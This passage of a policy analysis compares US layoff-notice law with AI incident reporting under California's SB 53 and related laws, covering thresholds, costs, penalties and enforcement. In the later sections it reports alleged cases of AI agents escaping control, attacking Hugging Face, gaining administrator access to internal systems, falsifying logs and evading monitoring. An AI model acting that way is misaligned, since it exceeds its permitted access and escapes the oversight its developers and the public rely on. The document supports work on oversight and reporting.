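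The legislature made the test easier to meet. In June 2026, an analysis for the California Legislature described a version that covered only layoffs "caused in whole" by AI or other automation, which would have excluded nearly every layoff with a second cause.

Earlier versions also went further than the final law in some ways. Larger employers would have had to give workers displaced by technology the first chance at other jobs in the company. Employers would also have had to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The final law only requires the department to study AI's effects on hiring and report by January 1, 2028. This leaves a large gap, because a company can eliminate many jobs without layoffs by not replacing people who leave.

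Removing the right to other jobs may have made honest answers more likely, since employers now have less to lose by admitting that AI was a cause. The Automation Displacement Protection Act, a bill introduced in New York in 2026, would give them more to lose. National Law Review explains that workers displaced by technology would get a 90-day transition period, with either continued pay or retraining. For 50 workers who each earn $200 a day, 64 workdays of pay would cost $640,000, which an employer might avoid by blaming the layoff on the economy. The bill would also impose fines of up to $10,000 a day for willful violations, but the state would have to prove that the employer knew the real reason.

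### Connecticut, New York's annual reports and the federal bill

The table compares New York's checkbox and SB 951 with three other measures for collecting similar information. Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 has been in force since October 2026. The other two, a New York bill and a federal bill, have not become law.

| Measure | What counts as AI-caused | Who must answer | Penalty for a wrong answer |
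|---|---|---|---|
| New York's checkbox | Automation "contributed" to the layoff | Employers that file a state layoff notice | None specified |
| California's SB 951 | AI or automation caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part" | Employers that owe a state layoff notice | None specified |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | The layoff is connected to AI or other technological change | Employers that file a WARN notice | Giella mentions none |
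| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Job losses "due in full or in part" to AI | Businesses with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded companies, that operate in the state | None specified |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | "AI-related" layoffs | Companies and federal agencies | Giella mentions none |

Connecticut's approach is similar to New York's checkbox, so employers may not report AI-related layoffs there either. Its test is broad enough that an employer that had adopted almost any new technology before a layoff might have to consider whether the two were connected.

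The AI Labor Information Act, proposed in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would require businesses to report by March 1 each year on the previous calendar year, separately from any layoff notice. They would estimate how many employees AI had displaced, how many people they had hired because of it, and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill. The state would therefore learn about jobs that disappear without a layoff. Businesses would also describe what they use AI for and how people oversee it.

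In the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), the bill's sponsors argue for a yearly dataset showing which industries and regions are losing or gaining jobs, so that the state knows where to invest in training. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, warned in National Law Review that without a standard way to measure AI's effects, the totals could lead legislators to wrong conclusions.

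Frazier's objection is serious. The company with 200 customer service agents could defend reporting either 24 or 40 displaced workers. It could also report zero. The bill would fine a company up to $500 for each day it fails to report, and would let it avoid some or all of the fine by fixing the problem within 90 days. Employers would therefore have good reason to send a report but much less reason to make it accurate.

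State Senator George Borrello, who voted against the bill, asked whether it would count if he used ChatGPT to make an advertisement instead of hiring someone. He suggested that the Department of Labor survey employers instead, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). If the answers were confidential, as they were in the old federal layoff statistics, employers would have less reason to hide AI's part in a layoff, but they would still find it hard to divide the job losses among several causes.

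Both houses passed the bill in June 2026, by 38 votes to 22 in the Senate and 105 to 35 in the Assembly. Hochul has until the end of the year to decide, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). By early December she did not appear to have signed or vetoed it. Her approval is far from certain, since in November she vetoed a bill that would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their output might be inaccurate (Clark, *Full list*, 2026). If she signs the labor bill, the first reports will be due on March 1, 2027, unless an amendment postpones them. Companies would have to estimate AI's effects during 2026, when many had no system for tracking those effects.

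Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the federal bill in 2025, and three House members introduced a version in June 2026. Employers would report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor, which would publish the results. The department does not receive WARN notices today, so the bill would give the country its first official count of such layoffs. A national rule would also allow comparisons between states, which are difficult when one state asks whether AI contributed at all and another asks only whether it contributed substantially. But a national count would have the same problem as New York's if employers had no reason to answer accurately.

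### Asking for facts before causes

A state could learn more by asking every employer that files a layoff notice about facts that the employer can look up:

- which AI or automation tools began doing work at the site in the past year
- which of the lost jobs included that work
- how much the site's workload changed over the same period
- whether the employer plans to fill the positions again

The company in the customer service example would report the new software and the 40 percent fall in inquiries. If it also reported the increase in inquiries per agent, an official could work out that the software accounted for between 24 and 40 of the lost jobs. The company would not have to decide whether AI was "substantial" or admit that AI had replaced anyone. If the company left out the software, the state could disprove its answer with a purchase contract or testimony from an agent who had used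 the software.

Facts like these would not prove the cause of any one layoff, since a company can adopt AI and cut jobs for unrelated reasons. With thousands of notices, though, economists could compare sites that had adopted a tool with similar sites that had not. The questions would have to focus on the work of the people losing their jobs. Otherwise the answers would be useless, because almost every large employer would truthfully report using some kind of AI.

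The same problem is worse in AI incident reporting, because the cause often determines whether a company has to report. An employer that denies AI's part in a layoff still has to send the rest of the notice. But under SB 53 or the EU AI Act, a developer that decides its model did not cause the harm may send nothing, so officials may never learn that the cause was in doubt.

Observable triggers, such as a model entering another organization's computer system without permission, would avoid this problem. The first report could then cover which model was involved, what it had permission to do, what it did and when, and which systems it reached, without judging cause or fault.

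The developer would explain the cause in its full report. Its explanation may be mistaken or self-serving, but officials could check it against the facts already on file.

If California switched to observable triggers, it could also stop asking developers why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident and let Cal OES classify each event. The office would then receive reports of borderline cases, which developers can now decide not to report.

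## What reports are used for and what they cost

A reporting threshold should be set where one more report is worth the time and money it takes to write, read and secure. Researchers have measured some of the benefits and costs of layoff notices. AI incident reports are too new for that, but SB 53 already limits how useful they can be by limiting who can read them.

### How state teams act on a layoff notice

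When an employer files a WARN notice, federal regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile require a state "rapid response" team to immediately contact the employer, the workers' representatives and the local community, and to visit the site. The team assesses the layoff schedule, the help workers will probably need and their chances of finding new jobs. It also explains how to claim unemployment benefits and arranges services such as workshops and job fairs. The duty applies however few workers the notice covers, so workers may also get this help when their employer gives notice voluntarily.

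Teams try to arrive early because, as GAO notes, workers are harder to find once they have left. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Rapid Response under WIA* (2013), which evaluated data from 2007 and 2008, found that teams contacted employers within a day or two of a notice and first met workers within 13 days. That leaves about 47 days before the jobs end if workers get 60 days' notice, but if they get only ten, they may be gone before the team meets them. When an employer pays its workers to give up their right to notice, the workers may be satisfied with the deal, but the state can lose its chance to reach them on site.

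Supporters of the WARN Act also hoped that notice would leave time to save some plants. The evaluation found few attempts to do so, because most employers had already decided to close for economic reasons the teams could do little about. It is also unclear how much the teams help workers find jobs. In a literature review for the evaluation, the U.S. Department of Labor (2013) found plenty of research on advance notice but relatively little on rapid response.

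### Notices as an early sign of job loss

Economists have also used the notices to try to predict changes in the labor market. Krolikowski and Lunsford (2022), in *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*, collected about 75,000 notices from 33 states, covering more than 8 million workers. They added up the affected workers by state and month, then tested whether increases predicted labor market changes beyond what recent trends would suggest.

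The notices gave one to two months' warning. When they covered 1,000 more workers in a state, new unemployment claims rose by about 270 the next month, a small increase compared with the monthly average of about 10,000. Growth in private employment slowed by about 2,100 jobs over two months. That is more than the 1,000 additional workers in the notices, which suggests that smaller employers were cutting jobs at the same time.

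In October 2008, the number of workers covered by layoff notices rose sharply, two months before layoffs did in the government's survey of employers. Adding data from the notices also improved forecasts of the national unemployment rate from 2008 to 2019 at horizons of more than two months. The improvements were modest, and many were only weakly statistically significant.

The notices cover only about 1.5 percent of private-sector layoffs, so reports can provide an early signal without covering every case. They do need to arrive steadily, and the states in the sample received about 2,600 notices a year between 2014 and 2019. The signal is least useful in a sudden crisis. When the pandemic began in March 2020, the median notice period fell to about zero.

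A single layoff notice is less reliable than the total across many notices. *Advance Layoff Notices and Worker Outcomes* (Fallick, Foote and colleagues, 2024) matched notices from five large states to employment records and compared the announced cuts with the largest fall in employment over the next six months. Its preliminary finding was that many announced job losses never happened. Some employers may have found new business, and others may have given notice as a precaution. These false alarms matter much less to an economist adding up thousands of notices than to a worker who leaves a job that would have continued.

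### What longer notice did in Sweden

The most detailed evidence on how notice affects workers comes from Sweden. Many collective agreements there give white-collar workers an extra six months' notice if they are over 55 and have been with the employer for ten years. *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024) studied people aged 52 to 58 who received layoff notices between 2005 and 2016. Workers just above and just below 55 should otherwise be similar, so a sudden difference at that age probably comes from the longer notice.

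Workers just under 55 averaged 6.7 months' notice, and those just over 55 averaged 2.6 months more. The older group also received extra severance pay worth about half a month's wage, because some employers preferred to pay workers to leave sooner. The older workers stayed in their old jobs 1.3 months longer and spent almost that much less time out of work. Their new jobs paid about 3 percent more, mainly because those who moved straight to a new job found better-paid work.

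Younger workers got more severance when more of the colleagues laid off with them were over 55, and the economists used this variation to separate the effects of severance from those of notice. They found that notice produced the benefits, while severance kept people out of work longer and did not raise their later wages.

They also estimated the costs by comparing revenue per worker at firms that had similar-sized layoffs but different notice periods. A worker's productivity fell by about a third during the notice period. Longer notice also led employers to keep some jobs that were no longer worthwhile. The table shows the resulting gains and losses per worker.

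| Effect of the longer notice | Value in months of wages |
|---|---|
| Less time out of work and higher pay afterward | +1.16 |
| Lower productivity during the notice period | −0.49 |
| Delay in ending unproductive jobs | −0.38 |
| Net gain | +0.29 |

Stockholm University's *Longer layoff notices boost job quality and cut unemployment, but hurt productivity* (2024) told the public that the benefits outweigh the losses. The best estimate is a net gain, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.4 months' wages to a gain of about 1.0. The calculation also leaves out any effect on hiring. Ehrenberg and Jakubson had warned in 1990 that if vacancies are limited, workers with notice may get jobs that would otherwise have gone to workers without it, and a comparison of individuals would count this as a gain.

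The Swedish workers already had nearly seven months' notice, so the study is weak evidence of what the first 60 days are worth. Those days could be worth more, since they give workers time to prepare for what would otherwise be a sudden dismissal. Ehrenberg and Jakubson cite an analysis of American workers displaced from 1983 to 1987, before the WARN Act, in which formal written notice made workers more likely to avoid unemployment. The effect was smaller than in earlier studies, which had also counted workers as having notice if they only expected to be laid off.

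### What notice costs employers

Some employers told GAO they feared that employees given notice would leave early or commit sabotage. Opponents of the Act had also warned that companies would lose business and use overtime instead of hiring.

GAO checked some of these fears with a random sample of 50 employers that had filed notices in 2001. Eighteen had closed or could not be found, and nine declined to take part. Of the 23 GAO interviewed, 17 said some employees had resigned after getting notice, but only two called this a hardship. Two had experienced sabotage.

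Resignations are partly an intended result of the Act, which gives people time to find other work. They can save the employer money if it no longer needs the work. They harm the employer when someone leaves before finishing work that nobody else can do.

The interviews are weaker evidence about rare but serious damage. If two of 23 employers suffered sabotage, the true share among similar employers could be from about 1 to 28 percent. A company that failed because notice drove away its customers would probably be among the 18 that GAO could not interview, and the employers that most feared giving notice may never have filed a notice.

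Studies disagree about whether notice lowers productivity. Ehrenberg and Jakubson reviewed studies from before the WARN Act and found no evidence that the best workers left first or that those who stayed became less productive. The Swedish study found a large drop, though over a much longer notice period. If productivity fell by a third during the Act's 60-day notice period, an employer would lose the equivalent of 14 of the 42 workdays. For a worker paid $200 a day, that is $2,800, compared with the $8,400 the employer might owe for giving no notice.

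The effect on hiring is even less certain. Ehrenberg and Jakubson cite a study of 23 countries that found weak evidence that notice laws increased the share of people with jobs but reduced their average hours. Its author thought employers were replacing full-time workers with part-timers, whom many of the laws did not cover. Fallick and colleagues cite more recent work by Guernsey, Kim and Lin, who found that the WARN Act can make companies less flexible and hold back innovation and growth.

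### Costs that employers do not pay

An employer's costs are only part of the comparison. Ehrenberg and Jakubson note that others pay for some of the unemployment benefits its former workers draw. If the workers draw $500,000 and the employer's unemployment insurance taxes rise by only $300,000, other employers have to cover the remaining $200,000. The town also collects less in sales and property taxes just as more people need its services. An employer has little reason to consider these costs, so it will probably give less notice than would be best for everyone.

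This is an argument for requiring notice, but the right threshold depends on which costs the legislature wants to reduce. Ehrenberg and Jakubson argue that a legislature most concerned about towns should base the threshold on the size of the layoff relative to the local labor market. Losing 60 jobs could do more damage in a town with 1,000 jobs than losing 600 would in Chicago. If the legislature is most concerned about the workers, it could require notice or severance pay even when an employer dismisses one person.

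AI developers don't bear all the harm from their incidents either. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face had to detect and stop the attack. Other developers may have the same weakness in their own systems, but a developer gains little by warning its competitors. So developers will tend to volunteer fewer reports than would be useful to everyone else.

### Who can read an AI incident report

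California officials have to do much less with an incident report than with a layoff notice.

| | Layoff notice | SB 53 incident report |
|---|---|---|
| What officials must do | Contact the employer and workers, and offer help | Review the report |
| How soon | Immediately | No deadline in the reporting section |
| Who else may receive it | Workers or their union, and the local government | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, if officials choose to send it |
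| What the public can see | In many states, the notice itself or a list of employers | A yearly summary without names |

The reporting section of SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, lets either Cal OES or the attorney general pass reports to a list of recipients. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The list does not include other developers or the owners of systems that a model has attacked. If a developer reports a flaw in software that its competitors also use, Cal OES has no clear way to warn those competitors, except perhaps through a federal agency.

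Access to reports within Cal OES may be narrow too. The office must restrict reports "related to internal use of frontier models" to staff with a specific need to know. This rule appears in a provision about developers' risk assessments, but its wording could also cover reports of incidents inside a company, which are the ones outsiders are least likely to discover.

The yearly summary will be too slow to warn other developers. If a developer reports an incident in January 2027, it might not appear in a summary until January 2028, and others could be exposed to the same problem in the meantime.

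Confidentiality also rules out uses that nobody has planned. Krolikowski and Lunsford could build their early signal because states published their notices or handed them over. Washington's employment department, for example, lists on its website the businesses that have issued notices, according to the state legislature. Researchers can't use California's incident reports this way. California could give a few vetted researchers confidential access, or publish quarterly counts, combining any categories small enough to identify a company.

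### What a report can cost a developer

California's four-item form takes little time to fill in, but a leaked report could do far more harm than the lost time. If the report explains how a model escaped from a closed computing environment, an attacker could use the same flaw until someone fixes it. If it explains how the developer detected the escape, it could reveal a trade secret to competitors or show an attacker what the monitoring misses.

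SB 53's confidentiality rules reduce this risk, but the risk grows with every agency that receives a copy of the report. The exemption from California's public records law does not apply to copies held by federal agencies, though federal law has its own protections for trade secrets.

Developers can avoid much of the danger because the form requires only a "short and plain statement". They can report that a model escaped through an unknown software flaw without explaining how to exploit it. Officials could ask for the technical details after the developer has fixed the flaw, or earlier if other companies need them to protect themselves.

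A developer may also lose customers who learn that its model attacked another company. Like the resignations in GAO's interviews, these departures hurt the company but may benefit the people who leave. In this case, the customers can choose a safer product. A legislature should give more weight to the leak of a security flaw, because that could harm people who have nothing to do with the developer.

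### When one more report is worth its cost

Whether near-miss reports are worth their cost depends on what officials do with them. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose each report takes a developer ten hours to prepare and an official one hour to assess, at $150 an hour for both. That costs $1,650. If one report in 1,000 also leaks and causes $1 million of damage, leaks add an average of $1,000 per report, bringing the total to $2,650.

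If a useful response to a report prevents $1 million of damage, the reports are worth their cost as long as at least one in 377 leads to such a response. At 1,500 reports a year, the total cost would be just under $4 million, so four useful responses a year would cover it.

Reports that officials never act on prevent no damage, but they still create paperwork and a risk of leaks. Lowering the threshold makes this worse because the added reports are about, on average, less serious events. Collecting reports of near misses is therefore justified only to the extent that the agency can respond to them.

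Reports can have some value even if no one responds to them immediately, because 1,500 of them could reveal trends that three could not. But someone has to analyze them and give legislators the results. Officials will usually learn less from the twentieth report of the same kind of failure than from the first, unless it shows that the failure is becoming more common.

Ziosi and colleagues say that how California sorts incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how it manages AI risks for years. The state could make that choice by deciding what officials will do about each kind of event before requiring developers to report it. If someone steals a model's weights, Cal OES could alert federal law enforcement. If a model enters an outside system, the agency could tell the system's owner. If a model finds a new way to evade monitoring, the agency could warn other developers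 without naming the company. SB 53 already allows the alert to law enforcement, but the other two responses may need new legal authority.

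## Enforcement and penalties

If an employer breaks the WARN Act, its workers have to sue to enforce it, and each can win up to 60 days' pay. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. An employer that dismisses 120 people earning $200 a day without notice could therefore owe $1.44 million, more than a frontier developer could owe for hiding a critical safety incident.

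### What workers can recover

No agency enforces the WARN Act, so employees, their representatives or local governments have to sue in federal court, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

*Administration and enforcement of requirements* (U.S. Code, 2024) requires the employer to give each worker back pay and benefits for every day of missing notice, up to 60 days. An employer that gave 20 days' notice owes the other 40. Back pay is based on the worker's final rate of pay or their average over the last three years, whichever is higher. Benefits include medical bills that the employer's health plan would have covered. Nobody can recover more than half the number of days they worked for the employer, so someone hired 80 days before the layoff can get at most 40 days' pay.

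The employer can subtract:

- wages it paid for the period of the violation
- voluntary, unconditional payments that it had no legal duty to make
- payments to others on the worker's behalf, such as health insurance premiums

A court can also reduce the amount if the employer proves that it acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to think it was obeying the law. In a Michigan case that GAO lists, laid-off workers who expected to be recalled won a ruling in 1998 that their employer should have told them the plant was closing for good. The next year the trial court found that the employer had acted in good faith, reduced the damages to zero and refused to award attorney's fees. In another case, a Mississippi court halved the damages although the employer had given no notice.

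An employer that doesn't notify the local government faces a separate civil penalty of up to $500 a day, or $30,000 for 60 days. It can avoid this penalty by paying the workers everything it owes them within three weeks of ordering the layoff.

There is no penalty for failing to notify the state, even though the state sends the team that helps workers find jobs. An employer that notified its workers and the mayor but not the state would break the law without owing anyone money. So would an employer that sent its notice on time but gave the state a false answer about AI's part in the layoff.

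### The difficulty of suing

A full claim by a worker who earns $200 a day is worth $8,400 if the court counts only workdays. Few lawyers would take a case that small on its own, so the Act lets workers sue on behalf of others in the same position. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1996 that unions can also sue for their members.

The court may choose to order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees. A New Jersey court reduced the fees of a union that had won its case. Workers may also struggle to find out how long they have to sue, because the Act sets no time limit and courts borrow one from state law. Judges threw out more than half of the 226 lawsuits in the Toledo Blade's analysis.

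Even workers who win may not get paid if their employer has run out of money. In a Pennsylvania case, workers sued a company that had lent money to their employer, but the courts held that the lender wasn't responsible for the missing notice. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter an employer that expects to be bankrupt before the case ends.

### Sixty days' pay or 42

Courts disagree about how much an employer owes for a full violation, because the statute requires back pay "for each day of violation" without specifying whether weekends count. If an employer closes a plant without notice and dismisses 300 workers who each earn $200 a day, each weekend day counted adds $60,000 to the back pay it owes.

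| How the court counts | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar days | 300 × 60 × $200 | $3,600,000 |
| Workdays | 300 × 42 × $200 | $2,520,000 |

The difference is $1.08 million. When GAO reviewed the cases in 2003, only the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, counted calendar days. The other appeals courts that had ruled on the question counted only workdays, reasoning that back pay should equal what the workers would have earned over the 60 days.

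The workday reading fits the usual meaning of back pay, but it makes the penalty weak. An employer that obeys the law pays its workers for 42 workdays and gets their work in return. Under this reading, an employer that breaks the law owes the same pay without getting the work, and it has to pay only if someone sues and wins. Lawyers on both sides told GAO that they wanted Congress to resolve the question, whichever side benefited, partly because employers could then estimate what a settlement should cost.

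### When silence is cheaper than notice

An employer saves money on average by illegally withholding notice if the amount it might owe, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is less than the cost of giving notice.

Paperwork is a small part of that cost. In GAO's earlier study, employers estimated that providing a notice cost less than $1,300 on average. The larger cost is keeping workers the employer no longer needs. If productivity falls by a third during the notice period, as it did in Sweden, giving notice to the 300 workers costs the employer a third of their $2.52 million in wages, or $840,000.

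Now assume an employer that gives no notice has a 20 percent chance of having to pay in full. The table compares the current remedy with two larger ones. The last row adds 30 days' pay, as the Fair Warning Act would.

| Remedy | Amount owed | Average cost at a 20% chance | Chance above which notice is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 workdays' pay | $2,520,000 | $504,000 | 33% |
| 60 days' pay | $3,600,000 | $720,000 | 23% |
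| 42 workdays' pay plus 30 days' pay | $4,320,000 | $864,000 | 19% |

Under these assumptions, only the last remedy makes giving notice cheaper than staying silent. The example leaves out legal fees and bad publicity, which would make silence more expensive, and settlements for less than the full amount, which would make silence cheaper. Employers may also fear a lawsuit more than its average cost justifies, which could help explain why notice became more common soon after lawsuits began to increase.

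Raising the chance of payment works just as well as raising the amount. If the chance doubled to 40 percent, the current remedy would cost an employer that gives no notice about $1 million on average. A state could raise the chance fairly cheaply by comparing new unemployment claims with the notices it has received, as BLS did for GAO, and telling workers when a notice seems to be missing, though the workers would still have to sue.

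### How employers buy their way out of notice

Employers can also pay workers instead of giving them notice. Representatives of employers and workers told GAO about two ways of doing this. One is pay in lieu of notice, where the employer sends people home immediately and pays them for some or all of the 60 days. The other is a waiver, where workers sign away their right to sue, sometimes in exchange for severance.

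The Department of Labor told GAO that neither the Act nor its regulations recognize pay in lieu of notice, and that failing to give notice does workers a significant disservice. But the remedy makes the practice safe for employers. An employer that pays its workers the full 60 days' wages and benefits owes them little or nothing more, and if it pays within three weeks, it also owes the local government no penalty.

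Paying workers to sign waivers can cost an employer less than giving notice. Suppose the employer in the example offers each of the 300 workers $2,500 to sign. With a 20 percent chance of winning $8,400, a worker's claim is worth $1,680 on average, so many would sensibly accept. If they all did, the employer would pay $750,000, $90,000 less than giving notice would cost, and would no longer risk a $2.52 million judgment.

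Courts have generally accepted deals in which workers waive their WARN claims. One federal appeals court upheld a worker's waiver in 2000, and another held that a release can cover WARN claims without mentioning the Act. The limits are less clear when the employer offers workers something it already owes them. In a New Jersey case, the trial court rejected waivers because the workers were already entitled to the severance they received for signing. The appeals court reversed and sent the case back because the union contract was ambiguous.

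The state and the town have no say in these deals between employers and workers, even though they lose their warning too. A law meant to give officials notice therefore needs a separate penalty for failing to notify them, which employers can't cancel by paying workers.

### Stronger penalties for layoffs without notice

New Jersey limits these deals. Since 2023, large employers have had to pay severance of one week's wages for each year of service, even if they give the required 90 days' notice. A worker can't waive this severance without approval from the state or a court. If the notice is late, the employer owes each worker another four weeks' pay.

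The four weeks of extra pay are a fixed amount, so an employer that gives notice one day late owes as much of it as one that gives no notice. Once an employer has missed the deadline, this part of the penalty gives it no reason to hurry. Damages under the federal Act grow by the day, so an employer that is already late can still save money by giving notice sooner.

In Britain, an employment tribunal can make a "protective award" to workers whose employer failed to consult their representatives before a collective redundancy. The tribunal sets the amount according to how serious the failure was. In April 2026 the maximum rose from 90 to 180 days' pay, three times the maximum under the WARN Act. Employers must also notify the government, and failing to do so is a separate criminal offense punishable by a fine, so an employer that settles with its workers still has a reason to notify officials.

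German law goes furthest. Employers there must notify the public employment agency before a mass dismissal, and the Federal Labor Court has treated dismissals without this notification as void, so workers keep their jobs and their pay until the employer dismisses them properly. In October 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a German case that an employer can't fix the omission by notifying the agency after the dismissals.

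Under the German rule, an employer can't validly dismiss workers in a mass layoff without filing the notice, and every dismissed worker has a strong reason to check whether it did. But one administrative mistake can undo hundreds of dismissals that were otherwise justified. In 2023, a panel of the same German court proposed abandoning the rule because it considered this consequence disproportionate.

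This is hard to apply to AI incidents, because a court can't declare an accident void. But a legislature could make something else the developer wants depend on reporting. For example, it could bar a developer that hadn't reported an incident with a model from releasing that model or its successor until it filed the report. This would cost a frontier developer far more than any fine in the state laws.

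### Fines under the AI laws

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). The same maximum applies if it doesn't publish a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement or fails to follow its own safety framework.

An earlier version of SB 53 allowed fines of up to $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the reduction among the changes the bill's supporters accepted to address opponents' concerns. The same round of amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to incidents that cause actual harm.

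A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer above the $500 million limit. For one with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005 percent. If the chance of being caught were one in ten, the expected fine would be $100,000, less than two hours' revenue for a developer at the $500 million limit.

The total could be higher if a developer committed several violations. The penalty section does not specify what counts as one violation, so a court might have to decide whether a report that is 100 days late is one violation or many. The legislature could settle this by setting a daily fine, as the WARN Act does for employers that fail to notify the local government.

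New York allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and its attorney general can sue to collect them. Illinois also leaves enforcement to public officials, since its law rules out private suits.

The EU's fines are much larger. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. Member states set the penalties for providers of high-risk systems, and national authorities will enforce most of them once those rules apply.

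Losing customers could hurt a developer more than a state fine. But customers will leave only if someone reveals that the developer failed to report an incident, and a developer that doubts anyone will do so has little to fear from either.

Only California's attorney general can recover the fine, so a developer can't escape it by paying the people its model harmed. This is one advantage of public enforcement over the WARN Act. The developer could still ask those people to sign a confidentiality agreement as part of a settlement, which would make it harder for the state to learn about the incident.

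### Who would notice a missing report

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026, notes that by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of its agents when the victim, Hugging Face, told it about the attack. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

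Victims with good security teams may be the best outside check on developers, and they can report incidents through California's public channel. But they may not know which developer's model was behind an attack, and there is no outside victim when a model deceives its developer or attacks the developer's own systems. The complaint describes such a case, in which groups of OpenAI's experimental agents gained administrator access to critical internal systems.

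Employees are more likely to know about those incidents. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whom the Assembly committee describes as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can take concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. The law also bars developers from using contracts or policies to stop them. Large developers must let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and must send them monthly updates on the company's response.

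The definition leaves out many people who might see an incident first. An engineer who is improving a model's coding ability may notice that it has falsified a log, but assessing that risk might not be part of the engineer's job. The legislature also removed contractors from the definition, though they often help test models. California's general whistleblower law protects some of the people left out, because it covers any employee who has reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of law. An engineer who knows that the company hid a reportable incident would probably qualify, but one who reports a near miss that the company had no duty to report might not.

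Protection from retaliation may also not be enough to persuade people to come forward. Someone who reports a small AI company could become known in an industry with few employers. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Even if California paid 30 percent, a whistleblower would receive only $300,000 from a single maximum fine, which may not make up for a lost career.

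The outside audits that Illinois will require from 2028 don't depend on anyone taking that risk. If an auditor checked a random tenth of a developer's internal security cases against its reports, the auditor would have a 10 percent chance of finding a single hidden incident and a 41 percent chance of finding at least one of five. Examining all the serious cases would be better, since a developer should have few of them. But an auditor can find only what the company recorded, and an auditor that the company chooses and pays may not look very hard.

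### The attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI

A state can also demand records, but the same lawsuit shows how slow that can be. The attorney general says OpenAI admitted losing control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

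These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the state's approach. A company spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The spokesperson added that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so most of the 80 losses of control probably did not qualify. They are weak evidence that OpenAI failed to file required reports. But they show that a company can have dozens of relevant events that officials learn about only after a public scandal and a formal demand.

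The attorney general sued OpenAI under California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which apply to all kinds of businesses, seeking money and a court order to stop the company's risky testing. Laws like these let officials respond to conduct that a narrow incident definition leaves out. State attorneys general (2026) also wrote to OpenAI in August, suggesting that it might have violated general consumer protection and data privacy statutes and asking it to preserve its records. That request matters because if a developer deletes its logs, it could be impossible to prove that it failed to report an incident.

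Private groups have used the unfair competition law too. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits name Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want a court order and argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems.

Such suits are unlikely to uncover many hidden incidents. The complaint's examples, including the Medicare breach and the false tip in Philadelphia, had already appeared in the news. If a case survives the early stages, the plaintiffs may obtain internal documents, but they first have to convince a judge that they have a right to sue. California generally limits private claims under this law to people and organizations that have lost money or property because of the conduct. Workers who get no layoff notice can show they have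 a right to sue much more easily, because the WARN Act gives each of them a claim.

### The Midas Project's accusation

Outsiders have had more success checking what developers publish. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The accusation concerned missing risk assessments, not unreported incidents.

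Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains how the group reached its conclusion. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of what it contains. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May. It promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign a tier from one to three for each:

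- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

The Midas Project then looked for those tiers in the safety documents for three later releases, GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and found none. OpenAI had assessed the two main models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no assessment for loss of control.

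OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices align with particular regulations. On that reading, the newer document describes work that OpenAI does elsewhere and may not require it to publish separate tiers. This defense is reasonable if assessments under the Preparedness Framework cover the same risks, but it is much weaker for loss of control if the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk at all.

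An earlier dispute also depended on the wording of a company's own policy. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread its Preparedness Framework, though it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It argued that extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed this model lacked that ability.

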